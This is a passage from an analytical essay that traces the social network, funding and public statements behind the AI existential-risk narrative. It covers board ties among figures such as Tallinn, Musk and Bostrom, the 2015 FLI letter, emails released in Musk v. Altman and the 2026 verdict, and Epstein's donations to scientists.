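| Musk | (Money through FLI) | Adviser (money through FLI) | Funder, adviser | (Money through FLI) | Investor |
| Bostrom | Founder | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser | – |
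| Tegmark | – | Adviser | Founder | Adviser | – |
| Russell | – | Adviser | Adviser | Adviser | – |
| Hawking | – | Adviser | Adviser | – | – |
| Rees | – | Founder | Adviser | – | – |
| Thiel | – | – | – | Funder | Investor |

The brackets mark the part of Musk's gift to FLI that reached the other three institutes. These indirect payments don't count as ties in the first calculation. Some of the blanks may be wrong, because Sandberg says that about a fifth of FHI's money up to 2016 came from private donors and does not name most of them.

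### Counting the organisations each pair shares

A table of people against organisations is called a two-mode network because it has two kinds of member. For calculation, the table becomes a grid of numbers, *B*, with eight rows and five columns, where each cell is 1 if there is a direct tie and 0 otherwise. Tallinn's row is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and Musk's is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1).

The transpose of *B*, written *B*ᵀ, is the same grid with its rows turned into columns. Multiplying *B* by *B*ᵀ gives a new grid of people against people, in which the number for persons *i* and *j* is

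(*BB*ᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *B*ᵢₖ*B*ⱼₖ

The sum runs over the five organisations. Each product in it is 1 if both people have a tie to organisation *k* and 0 if either of them does not, so the total is the number of organisations they share. For four of the pairs:

- Tallinn and Musk: 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 3
- Bostrom and Tegmark: 1×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 3
- Musk and Thiel: 0×0 + 1×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 1
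- Hawking and Thiel: 0×0 + 1×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×1 = 0

Calculating the same sum for every pair of people fills the grid. Each diagonal cell pairs a person with themselves and shows how many organisations they have ties to.

| | Tallinn | Musk | Bostrom | Tegmark | Russell | Hawking | Rees | Thiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Musk | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
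| Bostrom | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tegmark | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Russell | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hawking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rees | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Thiel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight people, 26 share at least one organisation. The exceptions are Thiel and Hawking, and Thiel and Rees. A diagram with a line for every shared organisation would make the group look tightly knit.

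Much of that density comes from two boards, those of CSER and FLI. The same seven people have ties to both, so any pair that shares one shares the other, and a score of 2 for Hawking and Rees means little more than a score of 1. The count also ignores board size, although two people on a large board are less likely to work together. A common correction counts each shared organisation as 1 divided by the number of other people in the table who have a tie to it. Both pairs scored 2 before the correction, but Tallinn and Thiel now score 0.75 (1/4 for MIRI and 1/2 for DeepMind), while Hawking and Rees score about 0.33 (1/6 each for CSER and FLI).

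### Without the advisory seats

Removing every tie that consists only of an advisory seat leaves 11 of the 23 ties and 6 of the 26 linked pairs.

| Pair | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Tallinn and Musk | FLI, DeepMind |
| Tallinn and Thiel | MIRI, DeepMind |
| Tallinn and Tegmark | FLI |
| Tallinn and Rees | CSER |
| Musk and Tegmark | FLI |
| Musk and Thiel | DeepMind |

Tallinn is in four of the six pairs and connects the Cambridge astronomer, the MIT cosmologist and the Californian investors, who otherwise have little to do with one another. Removing him as well leaves Rees with no links and only Musk connecting Tegmark to Thiel. Russell and Hawking drop out because they were only advisers. Bostrom, who wrote the book that made the subject famous, also drops out because nobody else in the table founded or directly funded FHI.

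Tallinn has the most links only if Musk's indirect funding is left out. If it is included, Musk would have the most, with ties to all five organisations and links to Bostrom and Rees. But FLI's reviewers chose the grant recipients, and they did so in mid-2015. The payments may explain later events at Oxford and Cambridge, but they cannot explain how the circle formed.

Removing all the advisers also excludes too much. CSER expected Russell to guide its researchers on AI, and according to MIRI's brochure, FHI's researchers regularly exchanged ideas with MIRI's. These ties probably spread more ideas than an investor's shares did. The table also leaves out junior staff, who may have spread even more. In 2015 Muehlhauser left his job as MIRI's executive director for a research job at GiveWell, which was then building up Open Philanthropy. His move created a tie that did not depend on any of the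 eight people in the table.

### The bias in choosing eight people

These eight people are in the table because they are famous for their links to AI risk, so the finding that they are connected mostly reflects how they were selected. The table would leave out a scientist or entrepreneur who worried about AI but joined nothing, as well as the far larger number who neither worried nor joined anything.

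The choice of people affects these figures, as adding a few less famous names shows. CSER's early list of advisers also included the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the philosophers Tim Crane and David Chalmers, and the geneticist George Church, as well as David Cleevely and Jonathan Wiener. Adding them would give the table 14 people and 91 pairs. If all six remained advisers and only Church had another tie, a seat on FLI's board, 83 pairs (91%) would share an organisation, compared with 93% in the original table. Without the advisory seats, only the same six pairs as before would be linked, and their share would fall from 21% to 7%.

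A fairer study would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as all past presidents of the AAAI or the founders of the hundred largest technology companies, and count how many of them had any tie to a risk institute. It would also need a careful choice of organisations, because a table with columns for Google, Facebook and the large universities would group these people with thousands who had never thought about extinction.

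### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

The Singularity Institute held its Summits every year from 2006 to 2012. Thiel took part in the Stanford Summit in May 2006 and the New York Summit in 2011. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel around the time of the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco, where Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke. They met Thiel at a gathering at his house, shortly before they started the company.

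Official filings fit this order of events. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists new share issues in December 2010 and February 2011. In April 2011 the company reported the appointment of Luke Nosek of Founders Fund as a director, and Tallinn's appointment followed in January 2012. SCAI's conference biography *Jaan Tallinn* describes him as a former "investor director" of the company.

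Fear of AI may have had little to do with Thiel's investment. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, which was an ordinary business concern. Google reportedly paid $600 million for DeepMind, which would have made Founders Fund's shares worth about $164 million. That is about a hundred times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI, although the fund's other investors would have shared in the proceeds.

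Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, also held 13,126 DeepMind shares. The table would place him in the same organisation as Tallinn, Musk and Thiel, but he only began warning the public about extinction in 2023.

### The public statements of 2014 and early 2015

The warnings that made AI risk front-page news came close together and often from people who already knew one another. Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek wrote in an article that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. When the University of Cambridge publicised the article in May 2014, it noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on CSER's advisory board. The four scientists were therefore less independent of one another than readers might have assumed.

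Musk said in a June 2014 television interview that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out badly. In August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. *Superintelligence* was published in July, after the interview, so it is unlikely to have started his worry, though he may have read it or heard its argument earlier.

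In his best-known warning, a BBC interview in December 2014, Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. His argument resembled Good's intelligence explosion, but with a worse outcome. Hawking was not an AI researcher and gave no new evidence, but far more people heard him than had ever read Good.

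In January 2015 Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. That spring he recommended Bostrom's book. Sam Altman, in his February 2015 essay on machine intelligence, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Altman and Musk both recommended Bostrom by name, and Gates named Musk. These endorsements are better evidence of influence than sitting on the same board, because each man was saying whose views he had found convincing. They support the defenders' claim that a written argument persuaded rich people, as far as public praise can be trusted. But they should not count as three separate judgements, because Gates may have been relying partly on Musk's.

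### Puerto Rico and the letter of January 2015

FLI held its first large conference, with 79 participants, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, though some later accounts wrongly put it in 2014. FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission, so the programme shows the subjects more reliably than what people said about them.

The scientific committee had 11 members. Three, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were DeepMind's founders, and two others, Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009. AI companies therefore helped to plan the event that made AI safety respectable, which fits the industry account. But leading academics helped too, and only one of the four main sessions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) was about the intelligence explosion.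 The others covered the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics.

Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Vinge, who had written about the subject in 1993, sat on the panel with Yudkowsky, Legg and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. The conference photograph includes five of the eight people in the table, Tallinn, Musk, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell, but not Hawking, Rees or Thiel. It also includes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, much of the research staff of its programme on future technology also attended, so the concerned minority was far better represented in Puerto Rico than in AI research as a whole.

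FLI circulated an open letter among the participants and published it on 12 January. The four-paragraph letter says that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and that researchers should work out how to gain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", describing this work as important and timely, but does not mention extinction.

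The letter came with a longer list of research questions, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Most of the list covers topics such as unemployment, self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and proving that software does what its designers intended. Near the end, it quotes Horvitz on the concern that people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems. He asks whether such outcomes are possible and what research would help, but does not say they are likely.

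Tegmark wanted a letter that people who disagreed could sign. Some signatories thought superintelligence could destroy humanity. Others, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought the press was harming AI's reputation by writing only about its dangers. Both groups could sincerely call for research into making AI safe. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many researchers considered this research respectable, but very weak evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

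Newspapers and websites often blurred this difference. Gizmodo's headline called the text a "letter of warning", though its article explained that the signatories were not asking for a ban on AI research. Hawking and Musk had both spoken of extinction in the preceding months, and their names probably affected how people read the letter more than its wording did.

More than 8,600 people had signed the letter calling for research by the end of 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that its July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons collected more than 21,000 signatures. The weapons letter was about a danger that people could already picture, and it asked for a ban, a much stronger demand than research. It drew far more signatures than the research letter, but signatures don't measure how much people feared AI weapons or superintelligence.

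### Effective Altruism Global and Asilomar

In August 2015 effective altruists held their yearly conference, EA Global, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and Melbourne. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that two of its founders, Viktoriya Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre, spoke at the Californian event, held at Google's headquarters. Musk, Bostrom and Russell shared a panel there with Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI. Tallinn spoke in Oxford.

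The conference gave these speakers a chance to reach people who had mostly joined the movement to help the poor. The panel fits Weiss-Blatt's theory that the movement used malaria nets to recruit people and then moved them on to AI. But the conference was held at Google and the organisers put the panel on its public programme, so by 2015 nobody was hiding the subject from newcomers.

FLI's next large meeting on AI drew more than 100 people to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met, in January 2017. Rees, Tallinn and Price gave talks or sat on panels, according to CSER (2017). The participants' biographies (Future of Life Institute, 2017) list Bostrom, who also spoke, as director of both FHI and the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center. Musk's gift from the previous FLI conference had helped to pay for the latter.

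The participants discussed a long list of draft principles, and FLI kept only the 23 that at least 90% of the group supported. The first principles cover uncontroversial subjects such as research funding, privacy and shared prosperity. The last five are about the longer term and go well beyond the 2015 letter. One is to plan against risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and another is to apply strict safety measures to systems that improve or copy themselves.

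By 2017, a text that mentioned "existential risks" could win the support of most people at a conference of prominent AI researchers. But the principle was that efforts should be proportionate to the expected harm. People could accept that whether they put the chance of disaster at one in ten or one in a billion, though they would then spend very different amounts on preventing it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, signed the principles and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity.

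About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people eventually signed. FLI had chosen the participants who decided the wording, so their 90% support does not represent the opinion of the field.

### Access, belief and the order of events

People who share a board or a conference are willing to appear together but may not agree, even when one funds the other's work. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute for years, but by 2025 he was attacking Yudkowsky in lectures as an enemy of technology.

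All four accounts of the narrative's origin would also lead one to expect these overlaps. Donors trying to manufacture fear would put eminent scientists on boards, and so would sincere believers who wanted a hearing. Transhumanists would found institutes with their friends. AI companies would send their founders to safety conferences, either to improve their image or because the founders were worried.

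The order in which each person's ties formed is more informative than their number. Tallinn read Yudkowsky in 2009, gave money to his institute, and joined DeepMind's board only around the start of 2012. His worry came before his stake in an AI company, so he cannot have invented it to protect that stake. Thiel also supported the Singularity Institute several years before he invested in DeepMind. But in 2006 its literature promised great benefits from AI as well as warning of its dangers, and those benefits may have been his main reason for giving.

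Musk owned DeepMind shares before January 2014, and his well-known warnings about AI began that June. He said he had invested to watch the technology, which would mean his worry came first, but he gave this explanation only after Google had bought the company. The share register and the boards he joined afterwards cannot show what he believed when he invested.

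## Emails and testimony from lawsuits and government releases

Private messages can show what someone believed better than a share register can. Lawsuits and investigations have forced several people to hand over emails and texts they wrote years before they were asked to explain themselves. People who write memoirs know how events turned out and usually want to look good. Musk and Altman, writing to each other in 2015, did not know that OpenAI would succeed or that they would fall out, although each was trying to win the other over.

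The public sees only a selection of these messages. Each side in a lawsuit asks for the documents it expects to help its case, and lawyers black out parts of what they release. Before the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited both sides to exhibits they had already listed. It also required them to publish the admitted exhibits every afternoon, which is why so many people could read them.

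In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited what Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety, could tell the jury. She allowed his opinions that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite them. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because he had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction without adopting them as his own. She did not decide whether AI threatens humanity.

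Copies of the same document can also differ. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the LessWrong website, hides the name of someone who wrote to Musk in January 2016. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies him as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

### Altman's proposal

The earliest email in the compilation is from Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he had concluded that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

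By late June Altman planned for the lab to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all". Altman's email does not show whether he had asked the other three, but it shows that he thought of Moskovitz as a possible overseer almost two years before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

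Altman also wanted to delay releasing a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. This gives some support to critics who think AI executives time their warnings to suit their businesses. But in May he had told Musk privately that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", which suggests his support for regulation was not just for the public.

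In November Musk wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", "action should follow belief". He was prepared to give the lab time he would otherwise spend on SpaceX and Tesla. The email is better evidence of his sincerity than his public warnings, because he wrote it privately and before he had a rival AI company to promote. He also thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

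The founders knew that a noble purpose would help them recruit. Musk wrote in December that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract talented people. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to the whole team, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the team felt great and thought DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. These messages do not show that the mission was a pretence, since founders can believe in a mission and also use it to recruit.

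### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

Much of what the founders wrote is about the danger that one company or person would control the machine, which is different from the danger in the AI risk narrative. Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The draft opening of the announcement included a promise to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands, and did not mention extinction. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

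The two fears can lead to opposite policies. A second strong laboratory reduces the danger of a monopoly, but it may also start a race and so increase the danger from a machine nobody can control. Hassabis raised a version of this objection in January 2016, when he told Musk that publishing AI systems openly would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex.

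Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which a machine's abilities grow extremely fast. He accepted that, in that case, openness could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied only "Yup".

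This exchange took place three weeks after OpenAI's launch. It shows that the founders knew the argument about sudden, uncontrollable machine intelligence and took it seriously enough to discuss its effect on their plans, though they did not conclude that they should stop. The exchange fits both the defenders' account of how the idea spread and Torres's observation that people who fear a careless builder have a reason to build first.

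### Page and the word "speciesist"

Musk gave the jury a more personal explanation on 28 April: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He testified that Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species, in this case over digital forms of life.

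Musk dated the conversation to 2015. According to a New York Times account quoted in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, the argument took place at a party, and some of the more than 30 guests listened. If so, other people may be able to confirm what Page said. According to another article quoted there, Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dated the quarrel to 2013. An insult that early would be a weaker explanation for OpenAI's opening at the end of 2015. The two men may also have argued more than once.

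Musk's quarrel with Page does not appear in any of the exhibits that The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026. In April 2016, when a newspaper columnist asked for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he and his co-founders had created OpenAI. He could have had this reason with or without a quarrel with Page.

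| Claim | Evidence from the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Musk regarded AI as an existential threat | His November 2015 email and earlier public warnings | The email does not show when or why the worry began |
| Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk | His email of 25 May 2015 | They may already have discussed it in person |
| The founders wanted an alternative to Google and DeepMind | Many emails from 2015 onwards | Concern for safety and ordinary rivalry are hard to separate |
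| Page called Musk a speciesist | No exhibit listed by 1 May 2026 | It rests on Musk's testimony and later press accounts, which disagree about the date |
| The insult caused OpenAI to exist | None | It rests on Musk's word, and Altman wrote the first proposal |

### How much Musk gave

The trial made $38 million the familiar figure for the gift. Other figures differ because they include pledges, cover different years, or come from people with a reason to make the gift look larger or smaller.

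| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | The commitment Musk wanted to announce in November 2015, including other donors' money |
| About $100 million | Musk's own claim on social media in March 2023 |
| $60 million | $20 million a year for three years, which Musk agreed to in 2016 |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI's figure in 2024 |
| At least $38 million | The figure in Roytburg's report of the trial |
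| $31.4 million | Gifts in 2016 and 2017, as confirmed by Musk's money manager in August 2017 |

Tech Emails, an index of the exhibits, dates Altman's request for $20 million a year to 25 February 2016. Musk therefore gave a little under two-thirds of what he agreed to that year, and well under half of what he later claimed. In August 2017, during an argument over control, he told his manager to withhold his usual $5 million quarterly payment. He continued to make smaller contributions, mostly towards rent, until 2020.

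Musk's share of OpenAI's early money was still large. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, and Musk's recorded gifts equaled about two-thirds of the combined total. This share is approximate because much of the money first went through a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, which probably explains why his 2016 gifts exceeded OpenAI's revenue that year. Other donors' combined gifts later exceeded his. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said these donors had given more than $90 million while it was a nonprofit, so Musk provided less than a third of all donations.

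In February 2023, after Musk had begun attacking OpenAI, Altman texted him that he didn't think the company "would have happened without you". Fortune (2026) found the message among the pretrial documents. Altman was trying to mend a friendship and may have been flattering him, but Musk's money, recruiting and promise to cover any shortfall make the statement believable.

Musk probably made OpenAI possible, but he did not create the fear that helped inspire it. Nearly all the writings that set out the danger predated his donations, and his $38 million mostly paid people to build AI.

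### OpenAI's reading: rivalry and control

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes". On its website, OpenAI attributes his campaign to jealousy, regret at leaving and a wish to damage a competitor. Much in the documents from 2017 and 2018 supports this reading.

In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move", because DeepMind was advancing so quickly. By summer 2017 he and the other founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, 11.01% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

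Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September 2017, saying they had been too afraid of losing Musk to raise their concerns earlier. They wrote that the founders had set out to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create, so it was a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

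Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, told him that month that another donor, Holden Karnofsky, was "irked" by the plan to form a company and might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Zilis heard this from Altman, so it is a second-hand account of Karnofsky's views. If true, a large donor was trying to restrain OpenAI's commercial turn.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He thought OpenAI would fail against Google and that Tesla had a better chance, and he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four OpenAI people to Tesla. That December, he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at "0%. Not 1%." He founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in February 2025 xAI and other investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers allowed evidence about xAI because Musk's credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue.

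Musk's wish to control OpenAI in 2017 weakens his claim to have acted purely as a donor protecting a charity. It does not show that his fear in 2015 was insincere, since someone who thinks AGI could give its owner power over everyone may honestly conclude that he should be the owner. OpenAI's account is also limited as evidence, because the company is defending its conversion to a for-profit company and benefits if the public sees Musk as a jealous rival.

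### The verdict

After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, deciding only that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, according to Fortune (2026).

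The time limit for suing was three years, and Musk sued in 2024. In September 2020 he had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", a statement that could persuade a jury he had known enough to sue sooner.

The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors also never reached the question of Microsoft's role, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff. OpenAI says on its website that the jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence", but the verdict did not resolve the dispute over why the laboratory began. Musk promises to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

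### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, while preparing for the trial, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, many of which had criticised its plan to restructure. It sought documents or testimony that would show whether Musk was funding or directing their work. This suspicion was a version of the claim that donors manufacture concern about AI.

OpenAI requested more than financial information. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that supported California's 2025 AI safety law, said that October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others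 his group had talked to about the restructuring.

Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded their groups. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by noting that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, which raised a fair question about its backers. The brief justifies asking about Musk's money and any contact with him, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state law that was not part of the lawsuit.

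Musk had funded one organisation that criticises AI companies, FLI, but his gift was ten years old and already public. It does not show that he was paying for opposition to OpenAI in 2025.

The Verge's list of exhibits includes no payment from Musk to the nonprofits that denied taking his money. On its web page about Musk, OpenAI alleges that he and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign, but it does not name a nonprofit critic that he funded. The help documented in the exhibits came from a competitor, Meta. In December 2024 Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of Musk's lawsuit, and two months later Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property.

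Only the groups' own word supports their denials, and a search by one litigant does not reveal every donor. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish any proof it found of Musk's funding. Its suspicion is therefore not evidence that donors directed these critics. Neither is Sacks's broader accusation a few weeks later, which did not rest on the subpoenas.

### The Epstein documents

Jeffrey Epstein, who gave money to many scientists, pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to sex offences involving a minor. He died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. A committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed his estate in 2025 and published thousands of pages that autumn. Congress then passed a law requiring the Department of Justice to release its own files, and far more documents followed in late 2025 and 2026.

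These papers were collected for purposes other than studying AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Epstein Estate Re. In Camera Review* (2025) lists the committee's concerns as sex trafficking, plea agreements and ethics rules for elected officials. The files contain emails, news articles, book drafts and publicity material. A person's name appearing in them is not evidence that the person did anything wrong, or even knew Epstein.

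A search for either Jaan Tallinn or Max Tegmark in epstein-data, an unofficial searchable copy of 1.39 million documents, finds pages from the House release. One page, from an editor's introduction to an essay by Tallinn, says he has given away much of his wealth to FLI, MIRI and similar organisations, and quotes Tegmark's praise of him. The gifts are Tallinn's own, but a reader who saw only the search result might think that investigators had found a financial link between Epstein and the risk institutes.

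The essay comes from a book. A publicity sheet with a nearby page number describes John Brockman's *Deep Thinking*, a collection of 25 views of AI due for publication on 19 February 2019. (John Brockman is a literary agent, not OpenAI's Greg Brockman.) The publisher's page for Brockman's *Possible Minds* gives the same subtitle and date and an almost identical description, so *Deep Thinking* was evidently an earlier title for that book. The released table of contents lists Brockman's introduction, *On the Promise and Peril of AI*, and essays by Stuart Russell, the physicist Seth Lloyd and others.

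Anyone could buy the finished book. The manuscript shows that Epstein obtained a copy, but it is not correspondence between him and the contributors. It also includes opposing views on AI. The publicity sheet lists Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark as deeply concerned about AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Steven Pinker as holding a very different view.

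Similar material is common in the files. Epstein Exposed, another unofficial index, describes a released biography of the computer scientist Danny Hillis as containing no allegations or financial transactions. For a search to be useful, a researcher has to establish what kind of document it has found, who wrote it and whether the named person ever sent or received it.

### Epstein's money and AI

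The best evidence of Epstein's gifts to AI researchers predates the recent releases. An MIT inquiry published in January 2020 found that he gave the university $850,000 between 2002 and 2017. The first $100,000 supported Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The rest came after Epstein's conviction: $525,000 went to the MIT Media Lab, where some of it supported the AI researcher Joscha Bach, and $225,000 went to Lloyd. The university's payment records establish Lloyd's tie to Epstein, not the appearance of his name in the manuscript of *Possible Minds*.

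The New York Times reported in July 2019 that one of Epstein's foundations had paid $100,000 towards the salary of Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wants to build AGI and helped popularize the term. The foundation also gave $20,000 in 2011 to Humanity Plus, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom had co-founded the association 13 years before the gift, and his role in founding it is not a financial tie to Epstein.

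Brockman's Edge Foundation, which publishes essays by scientists and brought them together with rich patrons, depended much more heavily on Epstein. BuzzFeed News found in 2019 that his charities had provided $638,000 of the $857,000 it had received since 2001. Edge published people worried about AI, and its annual question for 2015 was about machines that think. It also published many sceptics, and its other annual questions covered subjects from across science. Epstein's money helped maintain a forum in which the AI risk narrative appeared, but it did not fund the narrative itself.

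The closest reported link between Epstein and a risk institute is a $50,000 gift in 2009 to the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor. Confirming the gift would require a primary document, such as a bank record, a letter of thanks or a tax return. If one of Epstein's private foundations made the gift, its tax return for that year should list it, but a personal gift might not appear in any public record.

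Even if the $50,000 figure is accurate, it is about 3% of what Thiel's foundation gave the institute over the years, and 0.5% of Musk's gift to FLI. A gift of that size could have mattered to a small charity's budget in 2009. But the core of the argument was in print by the end of 2008, so the gift cannot have paid for it.

Contact with Epstein also does not show an interest in AI risk. The California Tech's *The Mindshift Conference* (2026) describes a meeting linked to him and organised by Al Seckel, a collector of optical illusions. Gerald Sussman, an MIT computer scientist who was invited, said he knew nothing about Epstein and saw no reason to refuse a rich man who wanted to talk about science. In September 2010 Seckel had offered to clean up Epstein's search results for $20,000, and he tried to get more about Epstein's philanthropy into Epstein's Wikipedia entry. A wish for respectability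 explains Epstein's gifts to well-known scientists at least as well as any view about AI does.

Some ties came too late to explain the narrative. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the economist Lawrence Summers appeared in the documents released that November, and he resigned from OpenAI's board the same month. He had joined the board only in 2023, nine years after *Superintelligence* was published. Most of the documented money for AI went to scientists trying to understand or build intelligence, including Minsky, Bach and Goertzel, and little or none went to people warning that machines might destroy humanity.

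## Interviews and fieldwork inside the institutes and funders

Researchers and journalists have asked people at the institutes and funders why they took up the idea of AI existential risk, and several insiders have published their own accounts. These interviews and accounts can include reasons that grant databases do not record.

### Judging without experts

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three projects that began separately, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and the history of transhumanism. For the transhumanism project, Taillandier carried out 46 interviews between 2016 and 2021 with people in transhumanism, existential-risk studies and effective altruism in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The article added 15 interviews on AI safety.

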